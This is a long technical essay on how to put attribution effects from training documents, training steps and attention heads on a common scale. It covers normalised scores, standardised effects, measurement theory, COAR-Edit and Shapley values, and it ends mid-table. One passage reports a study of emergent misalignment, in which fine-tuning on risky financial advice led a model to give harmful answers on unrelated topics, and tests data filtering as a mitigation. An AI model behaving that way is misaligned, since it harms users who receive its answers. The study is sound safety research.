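When an effect is expressed as a fraction of the full-removal effect, 100% is the effect of removing every unit of that kind, and its size depends on the kind of unit. Removing all the documents or all the steps leaves an untrained model with a margin of zero, which is a total effect of 4.0. Ablating all the heads leaves a badly damaged model with a margin of −5, which is a total effect of 9.0. The head's fraction is therefore smaller than it would be with a total of 4.0.

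Activation patching has a normalised score of a similar kind, but its total is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

normalised score = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

A score of 1 means the patched run behaves like the clean run, and 0 means it behaves like the corrupted run. When the researcher copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, the head's share of the effect is 1 minus this score.

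Suppose the corrupted prompt is "The capital of France is", after which the model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probability, so the corrupted margin is 0. The clean margin is 4.0. If patching the head lowers the clean margin by 0.90, the score is 3.1 / 4.0 = 0.775 and the head's share is 22.5%, which is more than the steps' 15%. If the corrupted prompt instead made "Sydney" more likely, with a margin of −5, the same fall would be 10% of the gap, which is less than the steps' share.

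Shares calculated this way don't have to add up to 100%. They can also be negative, or larger than 100% if patching pushes the margin past the corrupted value.

### Ranks and flipped predictions

Percentile rank is the percentage of matched random interventions with a smaller effect. If the effects of these random interventions are normally distributed, the documents rank at the 99.9th percentile, the head at the 97.7th and the steps at the 84th. The standardised scores give the same order, because both measures then depend only on the number of standard deviations from the mean.

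With other distributions, the order may differ. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of a distribution that can lie *z* or more standard deviations above its mean to at most 1 / (1 + *z*²). The scores of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 therefore guarantee only that the documents are at or above the 90th percentile, the head the 80th and the steps the 50th. If a few documents have very large effects and the rest have almost none, the head could rank higher than the documents.

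High percentiles are also hard to estimate. If the effects of random document removals were normally distributed, only about one in 740 would match the effect of removing the chosen documents, so the researcher would need thousands of retrainings to estimate that percentile well. A head can be compared with only 143 others. Ranks discard magnitude too, so the most important head ranks first even if ablating it barely changes the margin.

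The brittleness test instead measures the smallest removal that flips the model's prediction. One advantage is that the endpoint is the same for documents, heads and steps. If effects were additive and the researcher could find more units as strong as the chosen ones, reducing the margin from 4.0 to zero would require removing about 13% of the documents, five heads (3.5%) or a third of the steps. This gives the same ranking as the fall per 1%, for the same reason, and has the same weakness.

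The effects of removing several items don't simply add up, so researchers have to test removing them together. In *Datamodels*, for half of the test images, removing under 0.4% of the training images was enough to change the model's prediction. In one example from Shah and colleagues, ablating three of a ResNet-50's 22,720 components, about 0.01%, changed its label for a photograph from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen".

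These results don't show that predictions depend on fewer components than training examples. The networks and images were different, and the ResNet-50's prediction was already wrong. Each number is also only an upper limit. Shah and colleagues' edit shows that three components are enough, but ruling out a smaller set would mean testing every component alone and all 258 million pairs. A better search might find a smaller set, so the result depends on the attribution method as well as the model. That dependence is useful for comparing methods on the same kind of unit, but it makes different kinds of unit harder to compare.

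Removing data to flip a prediction involves training a new model, and if the original margin is small, a new seed alone might flip the prediction. The researcher can average the margin over many seeds, but then the result no longer describes one particular model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes a similar limitation of the LDS, which can't evaluate attributions for a specific checkpoint.

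### The dispute over standardised effects

Statisticians have argued about standardised effects for decades. The best-known one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In regression, the equivalent is

standardised slope = slope × standard deviation of the cause / standard deviation of the outcome

*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* quotes the statistician John Tukey, who wrote in 1969 that "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for interpreting data with correlation coefficients rather than unstandardised slopes. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, rejected both as measures of effect in epidemiology.

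The main objection to standardised slopes is that they mix the strength of a relationship with the variance of the sample, which the University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* calls their Achilles' heel. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 units per milligram in two studies, and blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 in both. If the doses have a standard deviation of 1 milligram in one study and 3 in the other, the standardised slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, even though the drug has the same effect per milligram in both.

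Baguley describes an experiment in which standardising reversed the order of two effects. The experiment used sounds to study negative priming, in which people respond more slowly to something they have just had to ignore. The slowdown was 86 milliseconds for older adults and 53 for younger ones. But older adults' response times also varied more, so their standardised effect was smaller (0.58 compared with 0.83). A reader who saw only the standardised effects would conclude that negative priming was weaker in older adults.

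Baguley notes that measurement error, the range of cases in the sample, and the design of the study can each change a standardised effect without changing the underlying difference. All three have counterparts in attribution.

Measurement error increases the standard deviation and so lowers the score. Suppose the researcher uses too few seeds, and the leftover training noise has a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard deviation for random document removals rises from 0.10 to √(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.22, and the documents' score falls from 3.0 to 1.3. The same noise lowers the steps' score only from 1.0 to 0.95. The head's score stays at 2.0, because ablation requires no retraining. The head now has the highest score, although none of the three true effects has changed.

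The researcher can correct for this noise, as with correlations. Reliability is the share of the variance that isn't measurement error, here 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Dividing the score by the square root of the reliability restores it to 3.0. Baguley warns that researchers rarely make such corrections and often underestimate the error when they do.

The score depends on where the researcher draws the random interventions from. If the random documents come only from pages about geography, their effects on the Canberra margin will probably vary more. A standard deviation of 0.20 would halve the documents' score to 1.5, again putting it below the head's. The researcher therefore has to say which documents, heads or steps could have been drawn.

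To illustrate the effect of study design, Baguley analyses the same reading times in two ways. If the analysis assumes that the same people read every kind of text, the kind of text accounts for 7.1% of the variance. If it assumes that different people read each kind, the share falls to 3.7%, because differences between people now count as error. In attribution, a similar change occurs when a researcher switches from paired to independent seeds.

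Standardised effects also have defenders. In *Odds per Adjusted Standard Deviation*, Hopper (2015) proposes a way to compare risk factors for disease when some are continuous, some are whole numbers and some are either present or absent. The proposal is to measure risk per standard deviation, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis and the design of the study. Hopper's aim is to compare how well each factor distinguishes people with the disease from people without it. This depends partly on how much the factor varies in the population, since a factor with a strong effect that hardly varies doesn't distinguish many people.

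Baguley accepts two main uses for standardised effects. A theory may be about the standardised effect itself, for instance when it predicts a correlation of exactly 1. Standardising may also help when researchers measured similar effects in different units, although Baguley says they should look for a more meaningful common scale first. One alternative is the percentage of the maximum possible score, which works for probabilities but not for margins, because a margin has no maximum.

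Attribution to documents, heads and steps doesn't fit the second use very well, because all three effects in the example are already in logits and there are no units of outcome to reconcile. The interventions differ, and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't make removing documents equivalent to ablating a head. The score is still useful for Hopper's kind of question, such as whether one set of documents stands out from other documents more clearly than one head stands out from other heads.

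Baguley recommends reporting the unstandardised effect with a confidence interval for most purposes. This shows the size of the effect and its uncertainty separately, while a standardised effect combines size and variability in one number.

### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

A comparison of two numbers may depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four types of scale by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

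| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | What stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers that identify heads | Whether two things are the same |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race | Which value is larger |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Ratios of values |

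*Basic Measurement Theory* formalises this idea by defining a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. For example, 110 degrees Fahrenheit is 1.10 times 100 degrees Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. The claim that one temperature is 1.10 times the other is therefore not meaningful without a choice of scale. But if the temperature rises from 60 to 79 degrees Fahrenheit one day and to 99 the next, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

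An effect is a difference between two readouts, so adding a constant to every readout doesn't change it. Calculating logits with logarithms to base 2 multiplies all the effects by the same number, so the head's effect is still three times the documents' effect.

The ratios between the effects change when they are measured in probability instead of margin. All three interventions start from a margin of 4.0 and leave margins of 3.7 for the documents, 3.1 for the head and 3.4 for the steps, so the head's effect on the margin is three times the documents' effect. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only possible answers, the interventions lower the probability of "Canberra" by 0.6, 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points respectively, which makes the head's effect about four times the documents' effect. The order of the effects stays the same because the interventions share a starting margin and any increasing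 function keeps the final margins in order.

The order of effects per 1% fails the test in another way. It depends on how the researcher measures the size of documents, heads and steps, and each of these measures can be changed separately. As we saw, counting tokens instead of documents can move the documents from second place to third. A statement about this order is neither true nor false until the researcher has chosen all three measures.

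Standardised scores and fractions of the full-removal effect pass the test for changes in the unit of the readout, because dividing one number in logits by another cancels the unit. The raw order also passes. But these three conventions give three different orders, so the test can't determine which one to use. *Basic Measurement Theory* notes that its definition may be necessary for meaningfulness but not sufficient. Each order is true of a different quantity, and the researcher has to decide which quantity matters.

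Stevens's scheme also affects how to combine results over many queries. Rescaling values without changing their order leaves the same case at the median but can change which case is at the mean. If a researcher treats percentile ranks as ordinal, the median rank over queries is therefore a better summary than the mean.

### Scales tied to a decision

One way to choose a quantity is to start from a decision. Suppose a researcher wants to weaken one behaviour without damaging the rest of the model. Removing documents, ablating a head and skipping steps are three ways to try this. The researcher can compare them by how much they change the target behaviour, how much they change everything else, and how much they cost. Baguley gives financial cost as an example of a common scale that suits some purposes better than standard deviations do.

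Shah and colleagues set up their component-editing method, COAR-Edit, in this way. The user supplies target examples, where the model's behaviour should change, and reference examples, where it shouldn't. An effective edit is a set of ablated components that meets two conditions:

average size of the change in margin on reference examples ≤ ε

average size of the change in margin on target examples ≥ δ

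The user's purpose determines the limits ε and δ. To find such a set, COAR-Edit first estimates each component's COAR score on every example. It then compares the component's scores on target and reference examples with a *t*-statistic:

*t* = (mean target score − mean reference score) / √(*s*²_T / *n*_T + *s*²_R / *n*_R)

Here *s*²_T and *s*²_R are the variances of the scores on the target and reference examples, and *n*_T and *n*_R are the numbers of examples. The user ablates the components with the highest values to lower the margin on the target examples, and those with the lowest values to raise it.

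The method needs few examples. Shah and colleagues edited an image classifier that did badly on some groups in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. They used 20 training examples from each group to choose 210 components to ablate, which raised accuracy on the worst group from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. On photographs of faces, ablating 26 components raised the worst group's accuracy from 47% to 85%, but overall test accuracy fell by 5%. They also edited an image-and-text model so that words written on objects caused fewer errors, raising its accuracy on real photographs of such objects from 54% to 86%.

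The *t*-statistic is good for ranking components within one edit, but it doesn't measure how much they matter. Its denominator is a standard error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose a head has a mean score of 0.30 on target examples and 0.10 on reference examples, with a standard deviation of 0.40 on both. Then *t* is 1.6 with 20 examples of each kind and 15.8 with 2,000, although the head's effect hasn't changed.

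Within one edit, the number of examples doesn't affect the expected ranking, because it is the same for every component. If both sets of examples grow by the same factor, all the *t*-statistics grow together. But comparing a *t*-statistic for heads over 2,000 prompts with one for documents over 50 prompts would favour the heads.

A high *t*-statistic can also come from a small but consistent difference. With 20 examples of each kind, a difference of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives *t* = 7.9, while a difference of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.50 gives *t* = 3.2. The component with the smaller difference ranks higher, although ablating it would separate target from reference examples only a tenth as much. Whether an edit meets the two conditions therefore matters more than the *t*-statistic used to choose it.

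The researcher needs to measure side effects on a shared set of reference prompts to apply the same conditions to documents, heads and steps. The next table adds invented figures for side effects and compute to the earlier example. The side effect is the average size of the change in margin on questions about other capitals.

| Option | Fall on target | Side effect | Fall per unit of side effect | Computing hours | Fall per hour |
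|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents and retrain | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 99 | 0.003 |
| Ablate the head | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Skip steps and retrain | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 95 | 0.006 |

Removing the documents is best per unit of side effect, and ablating the head is by far the best per hour of computing time. The two rankings still disagree, but the researcher can now choose between them based on the goal. Someone who plans to release the model to many users will probably care more about side effects, while someone testing a quick idea will care more about computing time.

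A ratio can make a useless intervention look excellent if its side effect is very small. If an option lowers the target margin by 0.01 and has a side effect of 0.0001, its ratio is 100. The Waterbirds edit caused no loss of average accuracy, so dividing by that loss would be impossible. Setting limits, as Shah and colleagues do in their definition, is safer. If the researcher requires the target margin to fall by at least 0.50 and allows a side effect of at most 0.35, only ablating the head qualifies. If the required fall is 0.25 and the allowed side effect is 0.05, only removing the documents qualifies.

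These comparisons help in choosing what to change in a model, but they don't explain how it produces an output. A head may be essential to producing "Canberra" and still be a bad choice for an edit, because the model also uses it for every other capital.

### Random removal as an alternative

Anyone deciding whether to remove chosen documents should also consider the simplest alternative, removing the same number at random. Rosser and Lee (AI Alignment Forum, 2026) tested whether filtering the training data could prevent a language model from learning unwanted behaviours during fine-tuning. In most cases, filtering worked no better than random removal.

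They started from a partly trained version of OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples of an assistant answering questions. They studied seven behaviours, including heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Four kinds of method scored the training examples:

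- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations
- another language model acting as a judge of each document
- comparisons of how fine-tuning changed the activations
- EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions

For each method and behaviour, Rosser and Lee removed the 10% or 25% of examples the method ranked highest, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with random removal of the same size. Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% that the methods ranked highest didn't make the model use such wording less. Removing the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

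Reference examples are necessary to distinguish a targeted effect from a general failure of training. Filtering with the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but the resulting model scored like the partly trained starting model on all the other behaviours too, so the fine-tuning had probably failed more generally. In terms of COAR-Edit's conditions, both the target effect and the side effect were large.

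The researchers checked their methods on a problem with a known answer. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers then removed half of the 12,000 examples and measured the rate of misaligned answers.

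| Examples removed | Risky examples among the 6,000 | Misaligned answers | Fall | Fall beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% | – | – |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% | 4.78 | – |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% | 6.57 | 1.79 |
| Chosen by activations | 4,058 | 6.14% | 12.58 | 7.80 |
| Chosen by the probe | 4,583 | 2.65% | 16.07 | 11.29 |
| Chosen by the judge | 5,837 | 0.00% | 18.72 | 13.94 |

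The last two columns are in percentage points. Random removal produced a fall nearly three quarters as large as EK-FAC's raw fall of 6.57 points. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the 1.79-point difference between the two has a standard error of roughly 1.7, even before counting randomness in training. The judge and the probe did much better than random removal, so they can work, even though they failed on most of the OLMo behaviours.

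Unlike in the invented example, the random intervention here had an effect, so it matters to subtract that effect before dividing. The table has only one random result, which leaves no standard deviation to divide by. The number of risky examples removed is also an unreliable substitute for a measured effect. The activation method removed 191 fewer than EK-FAC but lowered the rate of misaligned answers by nearly twice as much.

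Rosser and Lee suggest that the partly trained model had already learned most of the behaviours as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any assistant data could bring them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours, though some were weaker and refusal didn't increase. Refusal returned when they supplemented the coding data with the documents that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal. The experiments used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so full-scale training might respond differently to filtering.

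## Can each effect be expressed as a share of one total?

Dividing each effect by the effect of removing everything gives fractions that may not add up to 100%. For example, two articles that state the same fact can each have a fraction of zero. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the total among the units so that their shares do add up to 100%. It is the strongest candidate for a common scale, because a share of 5% seems to mean the same thing for a document, a training step and an attention head.

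### Dividing a margin among three documents

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. The members join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which the group's earnings rise when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. In attribution, the members are units, and the earnings *V*(*S*) are the readout when only the units in the set *S* are present. With *n* units, the formula is

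value of unit *i* = (1/*n*) × sum, over all sets *S* without *i*, of [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / *m*

where *m* is the number of sets without *i* that have the same size as *S*.

Suppose the Canberra model trains on only three documents. Articles A and B each state the fact, and document Q teaches the model to answer questions. The margin is 0 with no documents or with Q alone, 1 with one or both articles but not Q, and 3 with Q and at least one article.

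| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | Q adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, Q | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A, Q, B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, Q | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, Q, A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Q, A, B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, B, A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Every row adds up to 3, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. Each article gets 28% of the margin and Q gets 44%. The leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 2, which add up to only 2 and leave a third of the margin unassigned. In general, Shapley values add up to the readout with everything present minus the readout with nothing present.

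### Shapley values for data and for neurons

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, defined Shapley values for training data. The units are training examples or whole sources of data, and *V*(*S*) is the performance of a model trained only on *S*. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that people increasingly treat the method as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that older measures such as leave-one-out are inadequate when the valuation must be fair.

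*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) extended the idea to the convolution filters of a trained network. Here *V*(*S*) is the network's performance when every filter outside *S* is fixed at its mean output, without retraining.

The formula also extends to training steps. TracIn in its ideal form does something similar, because it credits each step with the fall in loss at that step. This is the step's contribution when the steps are taken in the order they ran. A Shapley value would average the step's contribution over all possible orders, and the values would add up to the same total.

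Ghorbani and Zou base their argument for training data on three conditions:

- A unit that never changes the readout, whatever else is present, gets a value of zero.
- Two units that always change the readout equally get equal values.
- If the readout is the sum of two other readouts, a unit's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Leave-one-out meets all three conditions, contrary to their claim that only the Shapley value, or a constant multiple of it, does. For example, if a unit never changes the readout, removing it from the full set has no effect, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. A fourth condition, that the values add up to the total, rules out leave-one-out. *Neuron Shapley* includes this condition from the start. The main advantage of Shapley values for a common scale is therefore that they add up to the total, which helps only if data, steps and components have the same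 total.

Computing the exact values requires the readout for all 2ⁿ possible sets of *n* units, so both papers estimate the values from a sample of random orders. Using such estimates, Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the ten filters with the highest estimated values from Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

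Shapley values can also be negative. In one test, a model used data from 22 health centres to predict who would develop colon cancer. The centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value, possibly because age was a much weaker sign of the disease among its patients. When one share is negative, the others add up to more than 100%, so the shares aren't quite proportions of a whole.

### The totals differ, and each kind of unit claims all of one

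Without any documents or training steps, the Canberra model is the untrained network, but the result of removing every component depends on the ablation method. In the earlier example with a margin of 4.0, the total to divide was 4.0 logits for the documents, 4.0 for the steps and 9.0 for the 144 heads. If another ablation method left a margin of −1 instead of −5, the heads' total would be 5.0 and their average Shapley value would be 0.035 logits instead of 0.063, although the trained model is the same.

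*Neuron Shapley* equates the sum of the filters' values with the performance of the full network, which is correct only if the network scores zero when every filter is fixed at its mean output. That is nearly true for Inception-v3, which chooses among 1,000 categories. But Ghorbani and Zou also studied a network that identifies gender from photographs of faces with 98% accuracy. With every filter fixed at its mean output, that network would give the same answer for every face and be right perhaps half of the time, so its filters' values would sum to about 48 percentage points rather than 98.

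The total for data also depends on which training stages are studied. If a researcher studies only the second stage, the question-and-answer stage, "no documents" means the model at the end of the first stage. If that model already has a margin of 2.5 logits, only 1.5 of the full 4 logits can be attributed to the second-stage documents. A document that accounts for 10% of this smaller total accounts for less than 4% of the full margin.

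The researcher could make the totals agree by using an unusual form of ablation, resetting each component's weights to their values before training. If every weight belongs to some component, resetting all of them gives back the untrained network. The totals for documents, steps and components would then all be 4.0. If only some components were reset, however, trained parts of the network would receive signals from untrained ones, which is another unfamiliar disturbance.

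Even if the totals were equal, the shares would not be on a common scale. The same 4.0 logits would be divided three times, once among documents, once among training steps and once among components, which makes 12.0 logits in all. Each kind of unit can be credited with the whole margin because the model would have no margin if any of the three were missing. A document's 5% share of the credit given to documents is therefore not on the same scale as a head's 5% share of the credit given to components.

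The number of units also determines the average share, regardless of what the model has learned. The average is 0.69% for 144 heads and 0.0001% for a million documents. A comparison between a typical head and a typical document therefore mostly reflects how many of each there are.

### One game for documents, steps and heads

The researcher could avoid counting the margin three times by putting all the units into a single game. In the simplest version, one unit stands for all the documents, one for all the steps and one for all the heads. The margin is 4.0 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The unit added last raises the margin from 0 to 4.0, and each is equally likely to be last, so each gets a third of the margin.

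Now suppose the researcher counts the heads as two units, both of which are necessary. The last of the four units to join gets all the credit, so averaged over all orders, each unit gets a quarter and the heads together get half. The heads' share therefore depends on how the researcher counts them, even though the model is the same. With *k* necessary heads, their combined share is *k*/(*k* + 2).

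Splitting the documents can have the opposite effect if they repeat each other. Suppose any one of *r* documents is enough. The documents get credit only if the steps and the heads are the first two units to join, because otherwise a document is already present when the later of those two joins. The probability of this, which is also the documents' combined share, is 2/((*r* + 1)(*r* + 2)).

| Units in the game | Documents together | Steps | Heads together |
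|---|---|---|---|
| One of each, all necessary | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Two heads, both necessary | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 144 heads, all necessary | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.6% |
| Two documents, either one enough | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 50 documents, any one enough | 0.08% | 49.96% | 49.96% |

In the last row, the documents together get less than a thousandth of the credit, although removing them all would eliminate the margin. Real training data often repeat facts, so a joint game could make data look almost irrelevant for the facts that the data support best.

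The researcher could prevent this by first dividing the margin equally among documents, steps and heads, and then dividing each share within its kind. But each kind then gets a third only because the researcher chose three kinds of unit. Counting the two stages of training separately, or adding the tokeniser or the optimiser as a fourth necessary part, would change each share to a quarter.

A joint game also needs a readout for every combination, such as half the documents, all the steps and ten of the heads. The researcher could train a model with only those ten heads, or train the full model and ablate the other heads afterwards, and the two margins may be very different. Documents and steps also overlap, because each step is an update on some documents and can't train the model without them.

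### Equal shares for units that work differently

Within one kind of unit, Shapley values have a consistent meaning, but they hide how the units depend on each other. Two units interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Suppose two articles together raise the margin from 0 to 2 in one of three ways:

| Relationship | Margin with one article | Margin with both | Shapley value of each | Fall when one is removed |
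|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each adds separately | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, so they can't tell the researcher what would happen if one article were missing.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives a formula that connects several common scores. For each unit, let *g*(*t*) be its average effect when every other unit is present with probability *t*. The leave-one-out effect is *g*(1). The Banzhaf value, another score from game theory, is *g*(½), and the Shapley value is the average of *g*(*t*) over all *t* from 0 to 1. For the two articles, *g*(*t*) is 2(1 − *t*) if either is enough, 1 if each adds separately, and 2*t* if both are necessary. The three lines meet only at *t* = ½, and each averages 1.

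The same problem arises for heads that compensate for one another. If a main head adds 1.0 to the margin and a normally inactive backup can recover 0.7 of it when the main head is removed, their Shapley values are 0.65 and 0.35. The backup gets over a third of the credit although it does nothing for this prompt in the intact model. This split is reasonable for measuring which heads can support the answer, but misleading as an account of which heads produced it.

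Ghorbani and Zou illustrate interactions with two neurons that help performance when both are present or both are absent, and harm it when only one is present. Suppose accuracy is 80% in the first two cases and 50% in the third. A neuron then lowers accuracy by 30 points if it joins first and raises it by 30 if it joins second. As they say, the Shapley formula takes this interaction into account, but it averages the two effects, so each neuron's value is zero. Removing either neuron from the full network would still lower accuracy by 30 points.

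### Predicting the loss of every copy

Any method that gives each unit a fixed score and predicts the effect of a removal by adding scores has a similar limitation. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* includes a short proof that such predictions leave out all interactions, however the method obtained its scores. The researchers propose a surrogate that keeps them. It predicts the readout for a subset as a sum of a few products:

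predicted readout = sum of *R* products of the form (*a*₁ + *b*₁*z*₁)(*a*₂ + *b*₂*z*₂) … (*a*_d + *b*_d*z*_d)

Here *z*ⱼ is 1 if group *j* of the training data is present and 0 if it isn't, and each product has its own values of *a* and *b*. For the three documents at the start of this section, two products are enough to give the exact margin for every subset:

margin = (1 + 2*q*) − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 + 2*q*)

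where *a*, *b* and *q* show whether documents A, B and Q are present. No set of three fixed scores can do this. The researchers also tested a variant called a tensor train, which multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group. Both forms can represent interactions among many groups without a separate number for every combination.

To test them, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch to add a chain of three numbers, starting again from 0 after 30. For example, starting from 2 and adding 4, 7 and 3 gives 6, 13 and 16. Each addition had an arbitrary symbol as its name, and the model had to learn what the symbols meant from training data. The largest version had 24 groups of data. The choice of groups determined whether the training data taught two of the additions in each chain, and three groups taught each of these with identical examples. The researchers included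 repeated examples only once, so removing a single group left the training data unchanged.

The 24 groups have about 16.8 million possible subsets. The researchers trained models on 1,024 of them (0.0061%) and fitted each surrogate to the log-probability of the right answer. The first column of results shows the squared error on new subsets as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average. The other columns show the typical error, in log-probability, in estimating the effect of removing one group or all three groups that taught one addition.

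| Surrogate | New subsets | One group removed | All three groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.918 | 0.56 | 3.70 |
| One score per group | 0.669 | 1.18 | 2.74 |
| Scores for groups and pairs | 0.348 | 0.96 | 2.13 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 | 0.78 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 0.56 | 1.40 |

An error of 2.74 in log-probability means the predicted change in probability is wrong by a factor of about 15, while an error of 1.40 means a factor of about 4. More data didn't help the surrogate with one score per group. Its error for removing all three groups was 2.56 with 256 subsets and 2.74 with 1,024, so the main problem was probably its additive form rather than too few observations. For removing one group, a surrogate that used only the number of groups did as well as the tensor train.

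The researchers designed this task to have strong interactions and used their knowledge of which groups taught which addition to propose arrangements for the tensor train. The advantage was smaller in more ordinary settings. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about people's sports and music, the sum of products explained 67% of the variance between new subsets, compared with 58% for one score per group. For a news classifier, Shapley values estimated from 128 training runs had a typical relative error of 0.33 with the tensor train and 0.36 with one score per group. Additive scores may therefore be adequate for some datasets.

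Redundancy can also mislead someone who uses scores to choose data. In a version with 12 groups, the researchers used each surrogate to try to pick four groups that together taught all the necessary additions. Leave-one-out effects, which were all zero, led to a complete set in only 10% of cases. Using one score per group succeeded in 65% of cases. The tensor train and two simpler surrogates with interactions succeeded in every case, so a surrogate doesn't have to describe every interaction well to lead to a good choice.

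### Scores that hold for a hundred steps

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested how well adding up the scores for individual pieces of training data credits a larger group when those scores are correct. They studied language models learning arithmetic and used the exact derivatives that MAGIC calculates.

The researchers trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four families of equal size:

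- **Worked examples** state a problem in a fixed format and then write out each intermediate result.
- **Primitive facts** are separate calculations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- **Verbal procedures** describe the steps of a calculation in English.
- **Code traces** write the steps as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test was 200 add-then-multiply problems in the format of the worked examples. For instance, the model might have to take 7, add 45 and multiply by 3 to get 156. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training, while models that had seen no arithmetic solved none.

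Lee and colleagues first tried to score every block of 512 tokens over a full training run of the smaller model. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies it by about 10⁵³, which is too large for the usual 32-bit format, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the gradient's size as it moved backwards made all the scores finite but not accurate. Their LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, and neither was clearly better than chance with only 12 retrained models per seed.

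Scores over short windows of training were much better. For the larger model, the researchers continued training from four checkpoints for 100 steps each, using 25,600 new blocks. They scored only those 100 steps, then repeated each window 48 times with a random 1% of the blocks removed.

| Window | Problems solved at its start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
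| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

The failed full runs used the smaller model, but short windows worked for that model too, so model size could explain at most part of this contrast. With 256 blocks per step, the smaller model's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Larger batches also went with better scores, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of batch size from that of window length. MAGIC has predicted full runs well in other settings, so its accuracy depends on how a particular model trains.

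A simpler score, the dot product of a block's gradient and the test gradient at one checkpoint, did much worse. Its LDS was 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows of the larger model where the researchers tried it. Its results didn't match retraining, even though they looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful.

Even when block scores are accurate, a block's share of the total in one run is almost no help in predicting its share in another. The researchers scored the same blocks in four windows of the smaller model that differed only in batch size, optimiser or a numerical setting. Rank correlations between the windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, with correlations from 0 to 0.08.

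### A family with a mean score near zero

The results for whole families were more stable. Lee and colleagues compared each family's share of the 5% of blocks scored most helpful, and of the 5% scored most harmful, with its share of the whole window. Before the skill appeared, worked examples were 2.8 times as common among the most helpful blocks as in the whole window, but also 2.6 times as common among the most harmful. Primitive facts were about 2.1 times as common in both groups, and web text was less than a quarter as common. These patterns held when the seed, batch size or optimiser changed.

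The helpful and harmful scores nearly cancelled, so each family's mean score was close to zero and changed sign between windows. Adding up the scores would therefore give worked examples a small share of the total, and a negative share in some windows.

The researchers then deleted whole families of blocks. Starting from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing, they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes. They did this with three seeds for each family and for a random set of 3,200 blocks.

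| Blocks removed | Problems solved, out of 200 | Difference from random removal | Frequency among helpful / harmful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 148.0 | – | – |
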